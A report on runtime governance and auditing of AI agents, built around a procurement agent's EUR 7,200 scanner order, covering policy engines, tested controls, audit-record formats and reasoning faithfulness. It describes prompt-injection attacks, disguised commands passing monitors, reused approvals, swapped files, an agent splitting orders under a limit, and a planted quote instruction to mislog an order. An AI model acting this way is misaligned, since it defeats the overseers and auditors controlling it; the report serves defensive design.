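Under default denial, the engine blocks any action that no rule allows. It blocks an agent's attempt to pay by company card through this enforcement point, even if nobody thought of cards when writing the rules. It also blocks catalogue searches until somebody adds a rule for them. This is a nuisance in the first week, but people will complain if the engine blocks something they need, while they may never notice if it allows something it should block.

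Rules can also conflict. Suppose the company adds a rule that denies all orders from a supplier under investigation. A EUR 3,000 order from that supplier now matches one rule that returns "allow" and another that returns "deny". Open Policy Agent returns an error, so the author has to rewrite the rules until only one can apply. In Cedar and FORGE, a prohibition always overrides a permission. This makes audits easier, because nobody can undo a prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere, but authors have to write every exception into the prohibition.

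*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed order of priority among rules as too rigid when several authorities issue them. Its policy language lets rule writers specify which of two rules takes priority. In one example, a permission for agents with a credential from a named compliance authority overrides a company-wide ban on exporting regulated data.

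If the engine crashes or doesn't answer in time, the rule set's default can't take effect, so the enforcement point needs its own instruction for handling the failure. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues treats every internal failure as a denial. Cedar is less strict about errors in single rules and skips any rule it can't evaluate. If a prohibition reads a missing field, Cedar ignores the prohibition, and a broad permission still lets the order through. Cedar's validator can catch many of these mistakes before deployment.

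Tests should also check whether a control system fails closed, meaning that it refuses requests when something breaks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) deliberately introduced faults into a control system, such as removing its policy file and corrupting requests, and it failed closed in 87.5% of the tests. The same study shows how failing closed can hide a fault. An undefined variable caused an error on every request of two types, and the system turned these errors into denials, which made it look stricter when part of it was broken.

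### What languages made for agents add

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Their example asks the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family. Adapted to the scanners, it becomes:

```
rule @large_order
trigger CreatePurchaseOrder
check
    task_total_above_5000
    !approved_by_head_of_purchasing
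enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model re-examine its plan. Rules can also respond to a change in the agent's surroundings or to the end of a task.

The rule is easy to read, but someone has to program `task_total_above_5000` in Python, and a reader can't tell from the rule whether that total includes tax. The "user" in `user_inspection` would be the warehouse manager, who would then approve her own request unless the company programmed a different response. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule mentions, whereas default denial would block it.

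The language of Joshi and colleagues is *deontic*, meaning that it deals with duties as well as permissions. It has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive an obligation in specified cases. Consider this requirement:

> After placing an order above EUR 5,000, the agent must file the supplier's confirmation within two working days.

A plain allow-or-deny rule can't require an agent to file the supplier's confirmation after placing an order. If the engine allows the order, its answer contains nothing about the confirmation. If it denies the order until the agent has filed the confirmation, the agent can never place the order, because the supplier only confirms after receiving it. A rule in the deontic language attaches the duty to the permission. When the engine permits the order, the software registers the duty and its deadline before the agent gets the result,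 and alerts someone if the agent misses the deadline. In the paper's example, a payments agent must report certain large payments to the US authorities within 15 days, unless the counterparty is exempt.

The deontic language differs less from general languages than the paper suggests. A Rego rule can return a list of duties along with its decision, but the company would have to build the software that tracks them. The deontic system guarantees that the duty is on record, but it doesn't force the agent to do it, so people have to follow up. The prototype answers in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, but it only simulates the credential check, and the paper demonstrates the language through examples instead of a trial with agents.

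FORGE adds a way to write rules about what influenced an action. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with arrows from each event to the later events that may depend on it. One of its rules reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule denies an action *a* if it sends something outside the company, untrusted text may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. A similar rule could stop the procurement agent from changing a supplier's bank details if the new account number came from an email. The graph is conservative because FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in the model's context, so one untrusted document can taint all of the agent's later actions in the same conversation.

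### Using language models to write the rules

Most companies have a lot of policy text and few people who can write Rego, so it is tempting to have a language model write the rules. The work has four steps: finding the rules in the text, drafting them in code, checking the draft and testing the result.

**Finding the rules.** *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested whether models could find the rules in the design documents and prompts of two company applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. The models had to pick out every sentence that set a rule and classify it as describing an allowed input, a forbidden input, an allowed output or a forbidden output. Security engineers prepared the correct answers.

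The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for the human resources application and 19.4% for the security one. The other three found between 2.8% and 17.8%. Some models copied the right sentences accurately but put them in the wrong category, and o1 scored zero on forbidden inputs in both applications. These models are one to two years old, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a missing rule is the hardest error for a reviewer to notice, because a draft with half the rules can look complete. To find missing rules, the reviewer has to check the draft for each requirement in the policy.

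Wang and colleagues had o1 write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent, three sample rules and, in two of three settings, examples of dangerous cases. They then tested the rules on new cases. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs written by a coding agent and, in five of eight scenarios, prevented a self-driving system from breaking the law. For a household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% (the share of flagged actions that really were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous actions that the rules flagged). They also describe the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which can't be right if the recall is 70.96%.

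Some rules were too narrow. A rule meant to protect configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for bad weather applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When the model had to prevent unsafe pouring of liquids, it banned all pouring, even watering a plant. A model drafting purchasing rules could easily make the same mistakes. It might cover purchase orders but not subscriptions because all its examples were purchase orders, or turn "avoid unnecessary spending" into a ban on new suppliers.

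**Checking the draft.** Palumbo and colleagues use two checks on rules that a model has translated from plain language. *Coverage* means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and *faithfulness* means that every rule has a basis in the text. Software can then search the rules for contradictions, redundancies and surprising conditions under which an action would go through.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, shows why the software search is worth doing. A Policy Card is a structured file that lists an agent's rules, duties, exceptions and logging requirements, and each rule allows, denies or escalates an action. A validator checks that the file is complete, that dates make sense and that the listed evidence matches across sections. It doesn't check whether the rules cover every case. The paper prints three rules for a bank's payments agent:

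- Allow a payment of up to 2,000 to a known recipient if all risk indicators are low.
- Escalate if the risk score is high, if the payment is 1,000 or more to a new recipient, or if certain other warning signs are present.
- Deny if identity checks have failed or the recipient is under sanctions, among other reasons.

A low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known recipient matches none of these three rules, so the engine applies its default. A high-risk payment to a recipient under sanctions matches both the second and third rules. A solver, a program that searches systematically for values meeting a set of conditions, could quickly find both cases.

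However, a solver cannot determine whether the company meant EUR 5,000 before or after tax. Someone who knows the purchasing policy has to read the rules, preferably with worked examples alongside the code.

**Testing the result.** Tests are most useful at the edges of a rule. For the Rego rule set, they might include these:

| Test request | Answer the company wants | Answer the rules give |
|---|---|---|
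| Task total of exactly EUR 5,000 | Allow | Allow |
| Second order of EUR 3,600 in one task, no approval | Escalate | Escalate |
| EUR 7,200, with approval for an order from another supplier | Deny | Deny |
| EUR 7,200, but the task total is missing | Deny | Deny |
| An approved order for EUR 7,200, sent a second time | Deny | Allow |

The last test fails because the approval still matches the order when an agent repeats the tool call, so the agent gets 24 scanners on one approval. The enforcement point can fix this by marking each approval as used and leaving it out of later requests.

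Jing encountered the same fault. An early version of the control system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making each approval valid for one use raised this to 100%. Another version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. In two of seven tests of this swap, the new file deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven swapped files ran. Design reviews had missed both the reusable approvals and the unchecked file.

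### Rules that code enforces and rules that a model judges

A language model can help write a rule without being involved in applying it. Once a person has approved the rule's Rego code, the same request always gets the same answer. In other systems, a language model judges each action as it happens, using the written policy as part of its instructions.

| System | Who or what writes the rules | What decides at runtime |
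|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, or a model whose rules people can review | Code, unless the rule asks the model to re-examine its plan |
| FORGE | People, or a model followed by checks | Code |
| Policy Cards | Compliance specialists | A gateway or the agent itself, depending on the design |
| Policy-as-Prompt | A model, followed by human review | A language model |

Mavračić describes both versions of Policy Cards as enforcement, but only the gateway can stop an agent that misreads its card or ignores it.

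Kholkar and Ahuja turn the rules they extract into instructions for a model that classifies each input and output as acceptable or not. They tested this on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. GPT-4o correctly classified 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs for human resources, and 70% and 68% for security. The smallest model, Gemma 1B, was right at most 42% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They regard GPT-4o's accuracy as useful for a first line of defence. It's hard to agree without knowing how the errors split, because wrongly blocking legitimate requests is a very different problem from missing harmful ones.

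Jing tested the newer models Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each was instructed to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and judged 150 proposed actions five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of those disguised to get past a filter. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 49% to 71% of the actions, depending on the model.

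The first two figures may overstate the failures. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers. If the head of purchasing received those requests, many of the answers counted as failures would be what the company wanted. The inconsistent answers are stronger evidence against using a model as the only check, because an auditor couldn't reproduce its decisions.

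The two approaches can overlap. A rule that requires approval for "IT equipment" might rely on a model to decide whether a scanner counts. The rule is code, but its result is only as reliable as the model's classification. Software can also learn rules from records of what agents have done. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), learned rules can cover new patterns of attack but lack the guarantees of fixed ones. In purchasing, they would also reproduce the company's past habits, including any it wants to stop.

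A model's judgement is most useful where no precise rule exists. For example, a model can flag an order that looks unrelated to the warehouse's work and leave the decision to a person.

### What tests of runtime controls have found

Koch cites two measurements with mixed results. In WebGuard, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. In ToolSafe, checking each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10%. The tests in the table below, which cover rules that code enforces, show much larger reductions in harm, as well as the controls' drawbacks.

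| Test | Harm without and with the control | Legitimate work without and with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Dangerous tasks completed: up to 78.6%, depending on the type of danger; then 0% | Safe tasks completed: 58.6%; then 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
| FORGE, office and banking tasks under attack | Successful attacks: 14.1%; then 0.9% | Tasks completed without an attack: 83.7%; then 62.5% | Average run: 5.9 seconds; then 7.7 |
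| FORGE, drug-safety research | Unauthorised data requests in 15 runs: 40; then none | Correct answers: 15 of 15 both times | Average run: 59.4 seconds; then 67.3 |
| Jing, commands on a computer | Successful disguised attacks: 98.3%; then 7.7% | Harmless tasks refused: none; then 11.1% | 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty log |

The AgentSpec result is the least surprising because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the dangers in the test. It shows that the software enforces suitable rules, but not that a company would think of them in advance.

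FORGE's results show how much the choice of rule matters. The tests under attack used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack, in which text from a tool is meant to redirect the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran everything five times with GPT-4o. All the figures in the table come from runs with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. A stricter set of rules, which blocked important actions whenever untrusted text was present, let through 0.6% of attacks but cut completed tasks to 33.2%. The rules in the table checked where each part of an action came from. They nearly doubled the completed tasks, while successful attacks rose by 0.3 percentage points. A simpler filter, which only limited the agent to the tools it seemed to need, let through 3.1% of attacks, with 73.4% of tasks completed. A company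 that handles mostly small orders might well prefer the filter.

On customer service tasks for an airline, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models. Following the airline's rules was part of the task, so blocking a forbidden cancellation prevented a mistake, and FORGE's feedback helped the agent try something else. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The first version of the paper reported that compliance rose from 48% to 93% with no violations under enforcement, so the compliance figure must also have counted something other than violations, presumably failed tasks.

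The drug-safety test most closely resembles the procurement agent's situation, since its agents needed a supervisor's approval before requesting certain data. They typically skipped this step without enforcement. When the rule was enforced, they received a refusal explaining what was missing, asked for approval and tried again. These retries caused most of the delay. In the airline tests, the enforcement decision itself took a median of less than a millisecond.

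Jing used 313 proposed actions to compare eight versions of the system, from no protection to the full set. Of the steps in the table below, only the last adds a single protection, and the earlier ones each change several things at once. The main measure was how many of 117 disguised attacks the system permitted:

| Protection | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% |
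| The full set of rules, structured requests and approvals | 30.8% |
| The same, plus a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits which files and other resources a program can reach. It accounted for all of the last drop and for every refusal of a harmless task. For instance, the rules allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. A company can avoid some of these refusals by giving the rules and the sandbox the same boundaries.

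The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing reran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes among those 66, but none of them was among the five that occurred. One real attack deleted a file on another drive, which the simulation treated as impossible.

For purchasing, the 30.8% may be the more relevant figure. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files, but an order for EUR 7,200 goes out through the same permitted connection as one for EUR 600. But purchase orders have fixed fields, so an agent has fewer ways to disguise them than it has with computer commands. When the system accepted only structured requests, it permitted 4 of 18 attacks (22.2%). One person tested his own design on one computer, so the same percentages shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

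Delay can grow as a system's log gets longer. In Jing's first version, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 lines. A better search method reduced this to less than a millisecond. The rules incur no model fees, whereas the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

### Why most alarms can be false

All these tests contain far more harmful actions than a company would normally see. In AgentDojo, about nine runs in ten include an attack. Suppose that in a company's daily work, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a check catches 95% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

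| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The probability that a flagged action is harmful is

$$
\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 0.045
$$

or about 1 in 22. The check is right about 98% of all actions, and yet 21 of every 22 flags are false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common.

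If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, 2,093 flags take about 105 hours. The larger problem is that a reviewer who has found nothing wrong with the last 21 actions will be inclined to approve the next one after a glance. If reviewers approve half of the harmful actions they receive, the company stops only 47 or 48 out of 100, although its check flags 95. Blocking all flagged actions automatically would avoid this, but it would also stop nearly 2,000 legitimate ones.

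Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags much more than catching more of the harmful actions would. Even if the check caught all 100, only about 1 flag in 21 would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions rather than 2%, about half of all flags would be correct. The company could also apply the check only where harm is more common. For example, if 1 in 50 changes to suppliers' bank details were fraudulent, about half of the original check's flags on those changes would be correct.

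The EUR 5,000 rule, by contrast, requires approval for every order above the limit without trying to predict harm, so no escalation is a false alarm in the sense of the table. Nearly all the orders the head of purchasing sees will still be fine, so he can stop paying attention, as he could with false alarms. The company can check for this by occasionally sending him a test order he should refuse, with the enforcement point set to block it whatever he answers.

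## What to record about each agent action

The enforcement point can write an action record as it checks the scanner order, but the company must decide in advance which facts to keep. It should generally keep a field only if some audit question can't be answered without it.

### The record for the EUR 7,200 order

Holding the order and later allowing it are two decisions, so each gets its own action record. The table lists the fields of the second record.

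| Field | Entry for the scanners | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record act-0417 in task-2093 | Which other actions belonged to this purchase? |
| Times | Decision at 10:32:41, result at 10:32:43 | Did the check come before the order? |
| Agent and version | Procurement agent 02, version 4.1.0 | Which agent acted, and had the company tested that version? |
| Model version | The vendor's release of 18 May | Did the agent's behaviour change because the vendor replaced the model? |
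| Delegation chain | Warehouse manager, assistant, procurement agent | Under whose authority did the agent act? |
| Tool and arguments | Purchase order for twelve scanners, EUR 7,200 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Data used | The supplier's quote and the warehouse budget | Did the price match the quote the agent had read? |
| Rule version and decision | Version 7 of the purchasing rules, rule 3, allow | Which rule applied, and did the software apply it correctly? |
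| Outcome | Order PO-88142 created | Did the order take effect? |
| Links | The held order and the approval | Who approved it, and what happened before? |

The record should contain the exact argument values that the gateway passed on, because an agent's summary such as "ordered scanners as requested" could describe 12 scanners or 120. For the documents the agent read, a reference and a fingerprint are usually enough. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the supplier later replaces its quote, the auditor can tell that the new file isn't the one the agent read, but she can read the original only if the company kept a copy.

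The rule's version number is similarly useless unless the company keeps the text of version 7. To rerun the check, the auditor also needs the facts the rule used, such as the task's running total at 10:32, which may be impossible to work out six months later.

The record should include the outcome as well as the decision, because the purchasing system could still reject an approved order, for example if the supplier's account is closed. The order number shows that the order went through and lets the auditor find it in the company's accounts.

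The finished record could look like this:

```json
{
  "record_id": "act-0417",
  "task_id": "task-2093",
  "decided_at": "2026-06-02T10:32:41Z",
  "recorded_by": "purchasing-gateway",
  "agent": {"id": "procurement-agent-02", "version": "4.1.0"},
  "delegation_chain": ["employee-3381", "assistant-agent-01",
                       "procurement-agent-02"],
  "effective_authority": "order_warehouse_equipment",
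  "action": {
    "tool": "create_purchase_order",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "S-118", "item": "scanner",
                  "quantity": 12, "amount": 7200, "currency": "EUR"}
  },
  "decision": {
    "result": "allow",
    "rule_set": "purchasing", "version": 7, "rule": 3,
    "facts": {"task_total": 7200, "approval": "gov-0087"}
  },
  "reported_by_harness": {
    "model": "vendor-model-2026-05-18",
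    "data_used": [
      {"document": "quote-5521", "fingerprint": "9f2c41..."},
      {"document": "warehouse-budget-2026", "fingerprint": "d07ab3..."}
    ]
  },
  "links": {"held_order": "act-0412", "approval": "gov-0087"},
  "outcome": {"status": "created", "order_number": "PO-88142",
              "at": "2026-06-02T10:32:43Z"}
}
```

The gateway records everything except the outcome before it forwards the order. It then adds the outcome as a separate entry under the same identifier. The example shows the two entries joined. If the gateway crashes in between, the auditor finds a decision without an outcome and knows to check the purchasing system for the order. If the gateway wrote the whole record afterwards, a crash could leave an order with no record.

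The approval appears only as a reference, gov-0087. The governance record behind that reference contains who approved the order, when, and what he saw.

### Where to capture the facts

The gateway handles the tool call, the rule and the decision, so it can record them directly. It has to rely on the harness, the software around the language model, for the model's version and the documents the model read. The example keeps these facts in a separate group, `reported_by_harness`, so the auditor knows they came from the agent's side.

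Recording inside the harness captures the most context, including the manager's original wording and plans that the agent dropped before making any tool call. But it may log a script that places several orders as a single action. The gateway records both refused and successful calls, but not calls that bypass it. Its record may also lack the result of a call if the purchasing system's reply is lost. The purchasing system has the order itself, including any changes that employees make later. It never receives the orders that the gateway refuses, and its only record of who placed an accepted order is usually the login.

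A company should therefore compare the gateway's records with the purchasing system's. An order without a matching action record suggests that an agent bypassed the gateway, which neither set of records would show by itself.

Records that an agent writes about itself are weaker evidence, because whatever makes the agent misbehave can also affect what it writes. Suppose a supplier's quote contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to order an extra scanner and log the order as a catalogue search. If the language model writes the log entries, the auditor will find a catalogue search. Entries written by the harness's code are more reliable, but an agent that can run programs on the same machine might be able to edit the log file.

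An outsider also has little reason to accept an account only from the party under examination. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that self-recorded data is useful for monitoring but can't by itself give a third party non-repudiation, meaning proof that the agent's side can't later deny. They want the tool or service to keep an independent record of each request as it arrived. Hood (2026) proposes a log whose operator signs the entries with a key that the agent doesn't control.

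*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lets agents record their own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels and recommends an independent recorder above that. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is too optimistic for most companies, because the same company runs both the agent and the gateway that records its actions, and after an embarrassing purchase it might well want to change the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't help if the operators of all the systems collude or if a service refuses to record what happened.

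### Carrying identity across agents and companies

The task identifier that joins the records has to pass through every agent. For the scanners, this would work as follows:

1. The assistant receives the manager's request and creates the identifier task-2093.
2. It sends the task to the procurement agent with this identifier and the chain so far, which consists of the manager and the assistant.
3. The procurement agent adds itself to the chain and attaches both to its tool call.
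4. The gateway copies them into the action record and passes them to the purchasing system, which stores them with the order.

W3C Trace Context, a web standard, already attaches identifiers to a request so that it can be followed through several systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose adding identity, delegation and the state of the agent's permissions. They suggest putting these details in new HTTP headers (labelled lines sent with a web request), such as Audit-Trace-ID for the whole task and Audit-On-Behalf-Of for the person or agent behind the request. The access token that the agent presents to a service could contain the same details instead.

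The chain is safer in the token than in an ordinary header. Any agent that handles a request can rewrite a header, so a compromised procurement agent could replace the warehouse manager with the finance director. If an authorisation server signs the token, the receiving system can detect such a change. Putting the task identifier in a header is less risky, because a wrong identifier makes records harder to find but gives the agent no authority.

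Carrying identity to another company is harder. Reece (2026) writes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens suit a single trust domain and a few delegation steps. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks his agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. His agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, he can't find out which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

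Linked records also reveal information to the other company. If the procurement agent sends its full chain to a supplier's sales agent, the supplier learns who asked for the scanners and roughly how the buyer organises its purchasing. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless code before the record leaves the company. Only the buyer keeps the list that matches codes to people. In a dispute, the supplier can present the code, but it depends on the buyer to look it up honestly.

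These records don't work well if agents share a service account. Suppose the procurement agent and an office-supplies agent both log in to the purchasing system as "svc-purchasing", and an order appears for laptops that nobody requested. If the order passed through the gateway, the gateway's record identifies the agent. If an agent bypassed the gateway and its controls, the auditor has only the shared login and can't tell which agent it was. The company also can't block one agent's login without blocking the other's. Separate accounts are an easy fix for both problems, but they don't identify the person who made the request.

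### How proposed formats compare

Tallam defines an evidence record for an action $a$ as

$$e(a) = \langle \Pi, D(a), \mathcal{C}, R, \chi, \mu \rangle$$

The elements correspond fairly closely to the record for the scanners:

- $\Pi$ is the full delegation chain, including what each person or agent in it may do.
- $D(a)$ is the decision, with instructions for the systems that carry it out.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of policy clauses behind the decision.
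- $R$ is a report on whether the network, identity, endpoint and data systems each did their part.
- $\chi$ is the set of identifiers that link the record to others.
- $\mu$ is the cryptographic seal that makes later changes detectable.

$R$ has no equivalent in the scanner record. It would be valuable in a large company, though less so in a company with a single gateway. Suppose an agent reads a confidential quote and the decision is to let it continue with fewer permissions. The identity system then has to issue a weaker login, and the network has to block outgoing email. If the login changes but the email block fails, $R$ shows that only the login change took effect.

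Tallam argues that anyone who reruns the recorded chain, action and clauses will get the same decision. But a decision about the spending limit also depends on the task's total spending so far, and the tuple has no element for such facts. The tuple also omits the model's version and the order number. A company could add all of these without changing the design.

Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, are closer to a format that programmers could use. Both are still individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone replaces them. Kühlewind and Birkholz published theirs in May 2026 and revised it on 7 September. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to form an official working group on the subject, but the IETF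 declined on 6 July.

Sharif's draft, whose version 01 dates from 19 August 2026, is the more detailed of the two. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action, the outcome and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Version 00 lacked this last field, so a log could follow its format without giving any evidence that a check had come before the action.

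The new field is an improvement, but its strictest requirements apply only to systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act. Those systems must write a record before any action that moves money. The procurement agent isn't high-risk, so the draft requires an advance record when the software holds the EUR 7,200 order but not when it lets the order through. Readers also need the field to interpret the outcome, because "success" on a record written in advance means that the agent may proceed, while on a later record it means that the action worked.

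For purchasing, the draft's main weakness is that it bans raw inputs and outputs from the records to protect privacy. A record of a tool call contains only a fingerprint of the arguments. An auditor who already has the original request can use the fingerprint to confirm that the amount was EUR 7,200, but she can't get the amount from the record itself. The company may keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. If it deletes that data after three months, an auditor who arrives after six months can prove that the agent sent something but can't find out what it sent.

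The draft also makes it hard to trace authority back to a person. When one agent delegates to another, the first agent's record identifies the second. But the procurement agent's own record has no dedicated field for the warehouse manager or the assistant, and its mandatory "parent" link leads only to the previous entry in the same session. An auditor who starts from the order may therefore never reach the manager.

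A company shouldn't rely on the draft's claims about the law. The draft appeared more than three weeks after the Digital Omnibus had postponed the EU's high-risk duties, but it still gives their date as 2 August 2026. It also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard about life-cycle processes.

Kühlewind and Birkholz have the opposite strengths. They propose four types of record, which the scanner purchase would use as follows:

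| Type of record | Scanner purchase |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The manager's request and the head of purchasing's approval |
| Action | The purchase order |
| Delegation | The assistant passing the task to the procurement agent |
| Authorisation transition | The agent's permission changing from orders up to EUR 5,000 to this particular order |

The last type is useful, and the other formats lack it. An auditor can replay the changes in sequence to establish what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, including permissions it had but didn't use. The sample action record names the agent, the person it acts for and the full chain, and its parent link leads to the request that caused the action.

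But the sample has no arguments, outcome, rule or decision. For the scanners, it would show that the procurement agent created a purchase order for the manager, but not the amount or whether the order succeeded. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, and a finished format may well add the missing information. Kühlewind's request to the IETF listed a data model for records as the only entirely new thing the work would require.

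### How far OpenTelemetry has settled

Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, so extending them would take less work than adopting a new format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* goes beyond single model calls to cover creating and invoking agents, with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation. An engineer can tell from the resulting traces which agent ran, on which model and for how long.

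Like the fields for model calls, those for invoking an agent don't cover the requester, the authority or a policy decision. If the gateway refused the scanner order, the trace could record an error type, but the auditor would need another field to distinguish a refusal under the spending rule from a network fault. Companies can add their own fields, but they then lose the common vocabulary for the facts an auditor needs most.

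The agent conventions are also still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five consecutive releases, including a new name for the model provider field. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice that the definitions have moved to their own repository. That repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

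OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools to keep using their older version of its conventions by default, so two tools in the same company may give the same fact different names. This is a small nuisance when debugging a recent fault, but a bigger problem when an auditor may search the records in five years. The company should therefore store the version of the conventions with every trace and keep its own audit fields separate from the conventions.

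### A shipped system: Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software that companies can install today. According to its tutorial, *Audit Logging & Compliance*, auditors will want to know an agent's exact actions and who gave permission for them. The toolkit's fields cover the actions much better than the permission.

Each entry contains an identifier, the time, the acting agent, the resource, the policy's decision, the matching rule and the outcome. It also has identifiers for the session and the wider task, and fingerprints that link it to the previous entry. A field called `data` accepts anything else, after the software removes secrets such as passwords. The order's amount, the warehouse manager's name, the model's version and the rule's version would go there, since none of them has its own field. Every developer would have to remember to add them and to use the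 same field names.

The toolkit also has no action or outcome value for the scanner order while it awaits approval. An entry's action can be allow, deny, audit, quarantine or warning, and its outcome can be success, failure, denied or error. The company could log a denial followed by an allowance, but the auditor would then have to read the free-text explanation to tell a hold from a refusal.

One of the tutorial's examples, which shows how to send entries to a database, saves nine fields but leaves out `data`, the matching rule and the policy's explanation. A company that copied it unchanged would record that the procurement agent successfully used the purchasing system, but not the EUR 7,200 amount or the rule that allowed the action.

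None of the formats contains everything in the scanner record:

| Field | Tallam | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz (sample action record) | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's version | Not listed | Required | No | If available | No separate field |
| Model version | Not listed | Optional | No | Model name, if available | No separate field |
| Delegation chain | Full | Only the next agent | Full | No | Only the target agent |
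| Arguments | Not listed | Fingerprint | No | Opt-in | In free-form data |
| Rule | Policy clauses | Optional | No | No | Rule's identifier |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, but no value for "escalate" |
| Outcome | Status of each system | Yes | No | Type of error | Yes |

A company that starts with Microsoft's toolkit can produce the full record by defining a list of required fields in `data` and having the gateway reject entries that lack any of them. This takes little programming, but getting the warehouse manager's identity to the gateway is harder.

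### What recorded reasoning can prove

Many language models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they act. For the scanners, it might read, "Supplier S-118 has twelve in stock and delivers by Friday, so I'll choose it." By design, the scanner record has no field for this text.

The agent's reasoning text is worth keeping outside the action record. It can show an investigator where to look, for example if the agent misread a delivery date. Sometimes it also shows intent. A line such as "two orders of six will each stay under the limit" would distinguish a deliberate split from a coincidence better than anything in the purchase orders. The company can't recover the text later by rerunning the model, which may produce different reasoning.

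The proposals differ on how to store the model's reasoning. Sharif allows only a fingerprint of the reasoning in the audit record. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let interaction records include the reasoning itself where the model exposes it. Some providers return only a summary, in which case the company would be storing that summary instead of the full reasoning.

The stated reasons may also leave out what influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail isn't evidence that an explanation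 is complete.

Other tests had more encouraging results. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, using pairs of opposite questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. It looked for systematically contradictory answers, each supported by plausible reasons. These occurred for 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR found that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when using it took complicated reasoning.

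These results are reasonably consistent, because a model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it in writing but usually has to work out a complicated plan in text. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to expose an agent that splits an order across suppliers and dates than one that prefers a supplier because of a flattering sentence in the supplier's quote. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current agents could be higher or lower.

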